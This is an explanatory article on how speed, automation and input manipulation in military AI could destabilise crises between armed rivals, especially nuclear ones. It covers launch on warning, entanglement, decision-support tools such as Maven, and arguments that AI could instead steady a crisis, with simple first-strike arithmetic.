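# How Speed, Automation and Deception in Military AI Can Destabilise a Crisis

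## Crises, warning time and automated forces: the basic ideas

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations and pick out targets, and some weapons use it to carry out attacks. Its effect on a crisis can differ from its effect on a battle. In a crisis, two armed rivals have fought little or not at all, and each has to guess what the other will do next, sometimes within minutes. Military AI could destabilise a crisis in three ways. Faster forces can leave leaders less time to check a report or wait for the other side to answer (time pressure). Machines can carry out steps that people used to perform, so an error or a reaction travels further before anyone judges it (automation). An opponent can also manipulate what a sensor or algorithm takes in to get the output it wants (gaming). Analysts disagree about how large these dangers are, and some expect better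 warning to make crises safer. Both sides use terms that strategists developed largely for nuclear weapons.

### Stability and escalation

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first. That pressure can arise even between governments that both want peace. Suppose a country would lose 100 units in a war if the enemy struck first, 40 if it struck first itself, and nothing if peace held. If its leaders put the chance of an imminent enemy attack at *p*, waiting has an expected loss of 100*p* and attacking has a certain loss of 40, so attacking looks better once *p* passes 40%. Now suppose the enemy could absorb a first strike and still retaliate with nearly full force, so that the country would lose 95 by striking first. Its leaders would then have to be more than 95% sure of an attack before striking looked better. The numbers are invented,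 but they illustrate two ways a crisis can become more dangerous. Leaders can come to think an attack is more likely, rightly or wrongly, or the advantage of striking first can grow.

Strategic stability is crisis stability between nuclear-armed states, and it rests on each side's confidence that it could retaliate. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that war is still possible under strategic stability, but should come only from a deliberate choice, because one or both sides saw no other way to defend a core interest. Horowitz concedes that the idea is much clearer in the abstract than in any particular case. Part of the difficulty is that outsiders can count a government's submarines more easily than they can judge its confidence in them.

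Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line one of the parties considers important. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes three mechanisms. Escalation is deliberate when a state raises the stakes on purpose, to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. For example, a state that is losing a conventional war might fire a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance. Escalation is inadvertent when a party acts deliberately but does not foresee that the act will cross an opponent's threshold. An air force might bomb a radar to open a route for its aircraft, unaware that the enemy relies on it to warn of a nuclear attack. Accidental escalation comes from a mistake, a malfunction or an unauthorised act, as when a pilot strays over a border and bombs the wrong town.

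Distinguishing these kinds of escalation is useful because they have different remedies. The RAND study recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clear thresholds on all sides against inadvertent escalation, and training, rules of engagement and firm command against accidents. Deterrence does not prevent accidents such as an opponent's pilots getting lost. AI can play a part in any of these cases. Software that mistakes an airliner for a bomber may cause an accident. Software that correctly finds the radar in the example above, sooner than an analyst would have, may contribute to inadvertent escalation without any technical fault.

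### Retaliation, warning and entanglement

A second-strike force is made up of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers are the usual examples, because an attacker must find them before destroying them. New nuclear powers generally lack such a force at first, and the RAND study describes the "use-or-lose" pressure that results when they feel threatened. A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's military forces, including its nuclear weapons. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure against counterforce strikes in the near term, but think smaller ones may become more vulnerable.

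A government that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack can plan to launch them in retaliation when sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This policy, called launch on warning, lets the government use vulnerable missiles before they are destroyed, but leaders must act on sensor data with no explosion to confirm it. Their time to decide is the flight time of the incoming missiles, minus the time taken by detection, discussion and passing on orders. False alarms, which occurred several times during the Cold War, are most dangerous under this policy. Russia and the United States keep forces that they can launch within minutes, according to SIPRI, while France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime.

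The nuclear command system, often abbreviated NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures that warn of an attack and carry an order for nuclear use. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026), a US lieutenant general, distinguishes the exercise of authority over nuclear forces from the hardware and software that make it possible. He argues that advanced AI can affect both, in very different ways. For example, the same program could cause a fault in a data link, which is part of the hardware and software, or misinform a president, who exercises the authority.

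Nuclear and conventional forces often share sensors, communications or launchers, which is known as entanglement. US early-warning satellites are the standard example. The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War* quotes James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that until the mid-1980s the United States used these satellites only to detect the launch of nuclear-armed missiles. Now they also help missile defences locate conventional ones.

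That second job makes them a target in a conventional war. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines a conflict in which Russia attacks the satellites so that its non-nuclear missiles can get past the defences in Europe. Washington loses part of its warning of a nuclear attack and may conclude that Russia is preparing one. Russia attacked deliberately and for a limited purpose, but crossed a threshold it did not intend to cross. Russia could also misread an attack on its own satellites. Russia Matters' *Entanglement* summarises a Russian view that Moscow might take the loss of its early-warning satellites for the prelude to a counterforce strike and begin the sequence for launching its intercontinental missiles. Under standard procedures, it would probably not launch them until land-based radars confirmed the attack or were themselves destroyed. A second,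 independent sensor therefore allows more time before a launch, provided that the sensor survives.

Weapons can be entangled too. Russia's Iskander system launches short-range missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads, and Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) note that several Chinese ballistic missiles have nuclear and non-nuclear variants that look much alike. An opponent who sees one of these missiles being readied, or destroys one, may not know whether it was nuclear.

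SIPRI records that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and a strategic early-warning radar. No nuclear use followed, which is mildly reassuring. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to see the loss of a radar as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. It could not have been so sure if the drones had been American. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine also explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons.

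### From sensor to weapon

Consider an air-defence battery on a coast during a standoff, with a rival's aircraft patrolling just offshore. A decision to fire passes through six steps:

1. Detect. A radar registers an echo from something moving fast towards the coast.
2. Classify. Operators or software work out from its speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile, an airliner or a flock of birds.
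3. Assess. Someone judges what the object means. A missile could be the start of an attack, a test gone astray or a decoy meant to make the battery reveal its position.
4. Recommend. A staff officer or a program sets out the options, such as firing an interceptor, sending a radio warning or waiting for a second sensor.
5. Decide. The commander picks one.
6. Act. The battery fires, and the interceptor steers itself to the target.

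Automation can enter at any of these steps, and it need not involve AI. Horowitz points out that much of the nuclear weapons infrastructure has run automatically since the 1960s without machine learning. Older software follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as raising an alarm if an object exceeds a set speed and altitude. Machine learning instead extracts patterns from examples. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the US arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. Machine learning is limited in nuclear warning because there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers have to train the algorithms on simulated ones.

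A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions to a human who decides. In the example, it works mainly on classification, assessment and recommendation. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places such systems in the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, which many officers know. The software turns raw intelligence into a single picture while a commander observes and orients, then generates and ranks courses of action for the decision. SIPRI divides the same work by function. Descriptive systems organise data, predictive systems estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive systems propose what to do. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a prescriptive system.

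Assessment is probably the hardest of the six steps to automate well. Agahi points out that missile-warning software may be good at detecting a launch, but whether the launch is a threat depends on the political and military situation. An officer may learn more about the object on the screen from three days of mobilisation or a cancelled summit than from its infrared signature.

Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once activated. People make their decision earlier, when they choose where to release the weapon, for how long and against what kind of target. Wood and colleagues describe a partial form, "last mile targeting", in which a weapon with only limited autonomy, or one that has lost its link to the operator, finishes an attack by itself. They argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply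 to another. The coastal battery example supports this, because a bad classifier, a persuasive recommendation and a drone that cannot be recalled would each need a different fix.

Two phrases describe how much control people keep. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop can only watch and stop it. If the officer at the battery does nothing, perhaps because she is unsure or jamming has cut her off, the battery fires only if she is on the loop.

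Neither phrase guarantees careful judgment. An officer with a few seconds and one screen may approve whatever appears on it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, makes this more likely. It also matters which steps humans control. A president can still make the launch decision after software has filtered everything he knows about the attack. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the United States pledged to keep a human in the loop for every critical action that informs or carries out a president's decision about nuclear use.

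How much control humans keep can also be a setting within a single product. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), seeks AI that fuses satellite, radar and intelligence data on space and missile threats. New data should reach the user's display within five seconds, and ideally within two. The alerts should support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A rival watching such a system from outside would have great difficulty telling which workflow was in use.

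### Where armed forces use AI in late 2026

The best-documented use is in conventional targeting, above all in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping them hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports Stanley's figure and a rise in Maven users from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September.

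These numbers show scale, and they come from officials who promote the system. They don't show how many of the targets software proposed or how many proposals people rejected. Steven Feldstein, a former US official interviewed by O'Connor, calls the time operators have to review a target "exceedingly small". On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so US commanders could raise the pace of attack without the fear of nuclear retaliation that governs a crisis between nuclear powers. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* that AI has not sped up everything the services have tried it on, and that some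 early results have fallen short of the hype.

In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Work on nuclear uses had not stopped, however, and they mention AI for the cybersecurity of the nuclear command system.

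Later accounts qualify this picture but do not overturn it. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) described AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise to support intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision-making. The organisation campaigns for safety reviews of nuclear systems, so it has a reason to stress the trend. But a ministry can give a technology low priority and still end up with it, particularly when it comes bundled with software that the conventional forces have bought. Agahi wrote in November that US early-warning systems remain semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the data.

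No government openly proposes to let an algorithm launch nuclear weapons on its own, though the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter whose workings remain in dispute. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found the idea easy to disavow, but they have made no formal commitments to renounce it. Shanahan thinks the larger risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe. Much of that AI will be used in conventional systems. Because of entanglement, the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces, a targeting tool with no connection to any nuclear weapon can still select an opponent's early-warning radar as a target.

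## The case that speed and automation make war more likely

In the pessimistic account, war can start even if nobody wants it and every machine works properly. Acting faster than the enemy is an ordinary military advantage, so each side automates. Each then fears that it could lose before it has time to respond, so it strikes earlier or hands more decisions to machines and junior commanders in advance. Leaders also have less time to discover that the attack they fear is not coming.

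Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has made this argument since at least 2018. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear security, has applied it to nuclear command. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer use it to support a ban on autonomous weapons. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer still judged that the weapons' strategic and ethical risks outweigh their military benefits. Michael Horowitz shares many of these worries but thinks the danger depends on how secure a state feels. RAND, in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis* (2020), dismisses as exaggerated Vladimir Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world, but still expects autonomous weapons to make future US–Russian confrontations less stable.

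### Why each side automates

A remotely controlled drone has to send video to an operator and wait for a command. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that a weapon with no such link avoids this delay, which gives it a clear tactical advantage over a remotely controlled opponent. The enemy also has no link to jam, and a drone can make turns that a pilot on board could not endure. An air force that requires human approval for each shot may therefore lose to one that does not.

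Defence creates the same pressure. The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that US Navy ships carry as a last defence against missiles. A crew can set it to find and engage them automatically, because they could lose the ship while waiting for a sailor's approval. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, concludes that autonomy is both a cause and an effect of faster warfare. Fast missiles lead navies to automate their guns, which gives attackers a reason to send more missiles at once, or swarms, which are large groups of drones that coordinate with each other. No human crew could direct each drone in a swarm at that pace, so the attack becomes more automated too.

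In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (Scharre, 2018) quotes him asking that May how the United States would respond if its competitors had "Terminators" that could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

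A force that makes worse decisions can still win if it makes them quickly enough. Suppose one force chooses correctly 90% of the time but needs a minute for each choice, while its opponent chooses correctly 70% of the time and needs a second. In the time the slower force takes to make one choice, its opponent will make about 42 good choices and 18 bad ones. Those bad choices may matter little in a naval battle but a great deal in a standoff where neither side has fired.

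On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre describes an "arms race in speed", in which militaries go faster than they would like because they have to keep up with their rivals. He likes the idea of a speed limit on warfare but does not know how anyone would enforce one. In an earlier article, *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he uses Chinese military academics' phrase "battlefield singularity" for a possible end point at which combat moves too fast for human decision-making. He expects this to take decades, if it happens at all.

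Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, also warns that competitive pressure could bring AI into service before anyone has tested it properly, leaving it more prone to errors and easier to subvert. That is plausible but not inevitable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a mathematical model of when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. In the model, the state that is behind holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. It may deploy the technology while still behind only if the rivals are highly hostile and it is fairly capable. A crisis between major powers is probably closer to that case, though the model does not measure how hostile Washington and Beijing are.

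Scharre himself doubts that militaries will automate everything they can. They tend to be conservative, as cavalry officers were when they were unenthusiastic about tanks, and many senior US officers want a human in the loop because they have seen machines get things wrong. He expects battlefield results to decide how much militaries automate, and thinks that finding the best use for a technology matters more than having it first. The claim that speed wins is therefore an assumption, well supported for a ship under missile attack but much less so for a campaign that depends on supplies, alliances or political patience. If slower forces under close human supervision regularly beat faster ones in realistic exercises, the incentive to automate, which the whole argument depends on, would weaken.

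### The arithmetic of striking first

The argument that faster weapons make a first strike more likely relies on the earlier comparison between striking and waiting. Let *F* be a country's loss if it strikes first, *S* its loss if the enemy strikes first, and *p* the chance its leaders see that the enemy is about to attack. Leaders who care only about minimising losses strike when *p* > *F*/*S*.

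With *F* = 60 and *S* = 100, the threshold is 0.6. Suppose that speed makes a surprise attack more effective, so that a swarm destroys more of the enemy's launchers in the first minutes. The enemy fires fewer missiles back, *F* falls to 40, and the threshold drops to 0.4. Leaders who put the chance of an enemy attack at 50% would have waited with their old weapons but would now strike first, even though the enemy's intentions have not changed.

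*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) similarly compared how each side would fare by striking or waiting, given the American and Soviet nuclear forces. It found no undue instability, which shows that two heavily armed rivals can have a high threshold after decades of competition. It also found that cutting the number of weapons alone would do little good and might do harm, because the types of weapon and the way each side based them mattered more. This supports the pessimists' focus on what new weapons can do rather than how many there are.

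Altmann and Sauer give three reasons to expect autonomous weapons to favour the attacker. They don't put the attacker's soldiers at risk, they can be cheap enough to throw away, and a swarm can come from many directions at once. None of these advantages would be radically new alone, but together they create a strong incentive to attack first. A small drone could carry only a few hundred grams, but that is enough to damage an antenna, a sensor or an air intake at a nuclear site. Even if an attacker had little confidence of disarming a nuclear power this way, Altmann and Sauer think the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

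The argument is weakest in assuming that speed lowers *F* more than *S*. The Phalanx is an automated defence, and better ones would reduce the damage from an enemy's surprise attack. If *S* fell from 100 to 60 while *F* fell to 40, the threshold would rise slightly, to about 0.67. If the enemy's defences and automated retaliation also kept *F* at 55, it would be above 0.9. Altmann and Sauer reply that military researchers are developing swarms to saturate such defences. Trials of swarms against defences could show who is right, though the answer may change with each generation of equipment. Altmann and Sauer also expect the escalation they describe only between rivals that both have autonomous weapons.

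So far *p* has been fixed, but it depends on what each side thinks the other fears. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as two rational players each allowed for the other's fear. As a crude example of how this might work, suppose both sides face the same losses, and each knows so little about the other's fear that it treats every value of the other's *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

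- With a threshold of 0.6, each side expects the other to strike only if the other's *p* exceeds 0.6, which has a 40% chance. Since 0.4 is below 0.6, both wait.
- With a threshold of 0.4, each side puts the chance of the other striking at 60%. Since 0.6 is above 0.4, both strike.

The fall in *F* therefore makes each side readier to strike and gives each side more reason to fear that the other will. The example assumes that governments know less about each other than they really do, and it leaves out alliances, diplomacy and horror at starting a war. Still, it shows how a change in weapons alone could turn a tense peace into a war that both sides regard as defensive. Schelling's preferred remedy, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, was a force that can survive an attack and respond "with care, control, and sensitivity". If both sides have such a force, striking first brings little advantage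 and the threshold stays close to 1.

### Less time to find a mistake

A low threshold is most dangerous when leaders cannot check what they believe. Suppose that before any alarm they put the chance of attack at 10%. Their sensor raises an alarm in 90% of real attacks and in 10% of cases where there is no attack. In 100 such situations, it would raise 9 alarms for the 10 real attacks and 9 false alarms in the other 90 cases, so the chance of attack after an alarm is 50%. Leaders with a threshold of 40% would then strike, while leaders with a threshold of 60% would not.

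Suppose the leaders had time to consult a second sensor, equally accurate and with independent errors. The chance of an attack would fall back to 10% if the second sensor showed nothing and rise to 90% if it also raised the alarm. With a threshold of 0.4 and no time to check, the leaders would strike on every false alarm from the first sensor. A few minutes to check would reduce that to one in ten, preventing nine out of ten mistaken wars without any improvement in the sensors.

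Altmann and Sauer conclude that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing", and Cold War experience fits this view. They recall that sunlight reflected off clouds, and training tapes fed into a warning system by accident, produced false indications of nuclear attack. People found the mistakes because the flight times of bombers and missiles gave them time to double-check. Two swarms deployed close together in a crisis might leave only a fraction of a second. If the software on one side mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, it would have to evade or counterattack at once or risk losing the swarm. Stock exchanges have suspended trading to stop runaway trading programs, but no authority stands above two hostile armed forces to halt them in the same way.

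Johnson also suspects that the main risk may be the temptation to act with confidence when a situation calls for caution, rather than a biased algorithm. Uncertainty about an opponent's next move makes planners careful. A program that appears to predict that move could make them feel more certain even though the prediction might be wrong, and a government that trusted it might try a provocation that it would otherwise have thought too risky. In the numerical example, its leaders would treat the 50% as much closer to 0 or 100%.

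Scharre's warning holds only if the time that machines save goes into acting sooner rather than checking longer. Automation could instead leave more time for checking, since a program could compare two sensors' readings faster than a person can. Scharre accepts that there is a legitimate case for using AI to give nuclear decision-makers more time and more reliable information.

### How machines may misread restraint

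Rivals in a crisis communicate partly by moving their forces. A government may send a frigate up to a disputed line to show resolve, then stop it there to show that it does not want a fight. An experienced officer on the other side can understand both messages. Software that scores threats by distance, heading and radar emissions might register only a warship that has come closer and switched on its radar.

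Johnson argues that algorithms pursuing preset goals cannot empathise with people, and so will struggle to recognise an adversary who shows resolve while trying to avoid war. An adversary might also misread an automated patrol, taking an aggressive manoeuvre made for purely tactical reasons as a message from the government. If both sides automate, each machine has to interpret the other machine as well as the people behind it, and no one has much experience of that.

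The evidence for this is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND judged that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Johnson makes the same claim but cites that report for it, so the two are not independent support. RAND describes the report, which draws on a wargame, as exploratory. Players in the wargame did find a new use for automation, changing the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve.

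Scharre makes the point about orders instead of signals. A government can tell its troops, "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." The instruction is vague, but people can work out roughly what it requires in circumstances nobody foresaw. He thinks a lot of autonomy would have made something like the Cuban Missile Crisis more brittle. But he allows that AI systems might come to understand the consequences of such orders. His interviewer pressed him, observing that language models already seem able to reason about context and stakes. That is a serious objection to Johnson's 2020 version of the argument, which describes machines with fixed goals. The objection is weaker for a weapon that must react in a split second, because it may only have time to run a short set of learned or written rules. Developers could test both kinds of system on recorded encounters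 in which one side backed down.

A state can also use automation itself as a threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The strategist Herman Kahn described a driver who tears out the steering wheel and throws it from the window to show his opponent that he cannot swerve. Johnson applies this to a state that automates its nuclear response but cannot prove it to its enemy before a crisis. Such a state is like a driver who tears out the wheel but keeps it inside the car, where his opponent cannot see it. The state has given up its own flexibility without giving its enemy a new reason to back down.

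A threat that the enemy can see and believe might work better. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade by autonomous vessels with orders to attack any foreign ship that comes within a set distance. Sacks considers the blockade most stable when the vessels behave predictably and the approaching fleet knows it, because both sides then understand how close a ship can come. If the vessels are reliable but the fleet doubts it, its commander has to gamble on whether they will attack. If they are unreliable and the defender has not communicated what they can do, neither side knows what will happen when a ship comes within that distance.

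A stable autonomous tripwire may be hard to achieve. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy weapon, so commanders have a military reason to avoid the predictability that Sacks's tripwire needs. Each side also has reasons to keep its software secret. Even a well-advertised line of drones might deter an opponent less than soldiers would. In 1961 the United States sent an army brigade to West Berlin, and Sacks describes such a deployment as a pane of glass that an attacker would have to break, with an American response almost certain to follow. Losing some drones commits a government to much less. RAND therefore suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

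### Why governments that fear defeat may loosen launch rules

Much of the speed will come from conventional forces, but the most dangerous response may be nuclear. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk based on the same work as Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills". He analyses autonomous weapons through two features, faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices. In remarks reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, he said that fighting at machine speed can let a country win a conflict sooner, but can also make it lose sooner.

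A nuclear-armed government may expect to lose a conventional war in days, or to lose contact with its forces in the first hours. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz explains that leaders in this position may fear having no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, even to prevent decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leadership. They could adopt launch on warning or pre-delegate, which means authorising officers in advance to fire under stated conditions, such as the loss of all contact with the capital. Either policy makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation. But launch on warning makes a false alarm more likely to trigger a nuclear strike, and under pre-delegation officers could mistake a broken communications link for the condition that permits them to fire.

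These choices can be reasonable for each government and still leave both worse off. A rival that learns of the new rules has to allow for a launch by mistake, which raises its own estimate of *p*. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure deliberate less and rely more on quick, intuitive judgment, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1. Hypersonic missiles could also shorten the time for decisions, but Horowitz considers AI distinctive because it combines speed with a temptation to leave the judgment to an algorithm.

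Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence needed to settle the question does not yet exist, and he observes that arguments of this kind generally make strong negative assumptions about how states will respond to uncertainty. He expects that the more confident a nuclear state is in its second-strike force, the less likely it will be to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. Researchers could test this by watching which governments change their launch rules as conventional war speeds up. If states with vulnerable arsenals kept their rules as strict as before, this last link in the argument would look weak, even if every earlier step were sound.

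## The case that AI can steady a crisis

Horowitz also sets out the opposing view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He observes that many predictions of nuclear danger from AI assume governments will act against their own interests, for example by giving machines control over weapons that no leader wants to lose control of. If governments don't act this way, AI might give leaders earlier warning and a clearer view of the enemy. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), adds that nobody had tested the pessimists' claims about escalation, which rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames. CSIS ran its own experimental games in 2023.

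Few people on this side of the debate want a machine to launch nuclear weapons. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argue in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI can be a stabilising force, but they also write, "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025). They favour narrower uses, such as more accurate early warning, searches for weak points in a country's own nuclear command system, and checks on arms control agreements using satellite images of nuclear production sites.

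### Earlier warning

Faster missiles leave less time between launch and impact. Horowitz reasons that software that recognises a launch sooner could give leaders back some of that time to think more carefully. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to de-escalate. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, expect better detection to reduce nuclear risk, but only "if properly implemented".

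One objection is that armed forces will use the time they save to act sooner, as US forces did in Iran. According to DefenseScoop, Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI can cut work that took hours or days to seconds, so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react". CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the 1,000 targets struck on the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

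But targeting differs from nuclear warning. Officers who save an hour choosing one target can use it to choose another. A government that learns of a missile attack two minutes earlier gains little by retaliating two minutes earlier, because its deadline is the moment the warheads land. It can use the time to check another sensor instead. However many minutes AI could save, they will help only if leaders keep them for checking rather than shortening their procedures to match the faster software.

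Refusing to use a good warning system can also do harm. Horowitz describes a "trust gap", a period in which a technology works better than its users believe. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles, even though the newer designs were already mature. This probably hurt their army's performance. A warning service that distrusted a reliable program could similarly ignore evidence that an alarm was false.

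### Less fear of surprise

CSIS starts from the idea that rivals in a crisis bargain through threats and commitments. The less each side knows about the other's strength and resolve, the harder it is to encourage restraint. Suppose a government sees a neighbour's troops moving towards the border and cannot tell whether this is an exercise or an invasion. Software that combined satellite images, radio traffic and railway movements might show that the troops had left their ammunition and field hospitals behind. That would lower *p*, the government's estimate of the chance of attack, without any change in either side's weapons.

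CSIS also argues that because wars are rare, a program that learned from past crises would tend to classify extra surveillance flights as routine, not as the start of a war. This would help prevent false alarms, but the same program might be slow to recognise a real attack. Nuclear warning software may not have this bias towards peace, because its developers choose how common attacks are in the simulated data.

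The Soviet computer program VRYAN is a serious counterexample. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that it assessed the risk of an American nuclear first strike, but Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. Its biased results contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise, Able Archer. A modern program could process equally slanted reports much faster without correcting the bias, so more information calms a government only if someone makes sure it includes reassuring evidence.

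Collecting information can also alarm the other side. Some players in the CSIS games wanted to send more surveillance aircraft towards their rival, but recognised that the rival's automated warning system might be unable to distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, proposes using AI to predict how an opponent would react. Peters, who works at the conservative Heritage Foundation, imagines a program that models Chinese decision-making, individual leaders, strategic objectives and the forces on each side. American planners ask what would happen if they destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The program might answer:

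- a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan
- a 20% chance of no response
- a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam
- a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii.

Commanders would treat the forecast as one input, and humans would still decide. This is appealing because planners already have to guess how China would react. A general who had assumed that a conventional attack carried no nuclear risk might reconsider after seeing a 12% chance of nuclear retaliation. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, also argues that AI affects nuclear strategy mainly by helping people think about escalation and bargaining.

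Peters argues that if AI can predict these reactions better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use them", but nobody has a good way to find out whether it can. Ten similar crises would all pass without nuclear retaliation about 82% of the time if the true risk in each were 2%, and about 35% of the time if it were 10%. Ten crises without retaliation would be weak evidence for the lower figure, and planners do not have even one American attack on Hainan to learn from. The program's percentages could give them the false confidence that Johnson fears. It would be safer to have the program list reactions that nobody in the room had considered, which can be useful even if its percentages are wrong.

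### Human error

Tired, angry and undertrained people make mistakes in war, and Horowitz thinks algorithms might improve performance by reducing reliance on such people. One of the Cold War false alarms described earlier began when someone accidentally used a training tape. A simple automatic check that the incoming data were live might have prevented the alarm.

People also correct machines. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Another difficulty is that copies of a program share their faults. Suppose ten coastal batteries see the same strange echo, and each crew has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a missile. The chance that all ten crews will be wrong is negligible. But if the batteries all run the same program and it misidentifies the echo as a missile, all ten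 will be wrong.

The argument is therefore stronger for adding a program to a crew than for replacing the crew, because the two are likely to make different mistakes. Horowitz warns that governments might employ fewer watch officers once they trusted the software. That would save money but lose much of the safety benefit.

### Why armed forces might keep control

Horowitz gives reasons to doubt that competition will push armed forces into automating too much, as pessimists expect. He writes that "militaries want their systems to work", and a weapon with serious safety flaws does not work well. Modern armed forces test their equipment strictly, and he calls the fear that AI may be hard to validate a key obstacle to its adoption in the US military. Commanders also like full control over their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction. Political leaders want to keep their options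 open in a crisis, and automatic escalation would limit them.

The United States' decision not to make its new B-21 bomber an uncrewed nuclear aircraft fits this account. In 2016 Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said he liked having a "man in the loop". Russia is an exception, as Horowitz admits. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, later named Poseidon, that would carry a huge nuclear weapon, though outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment.

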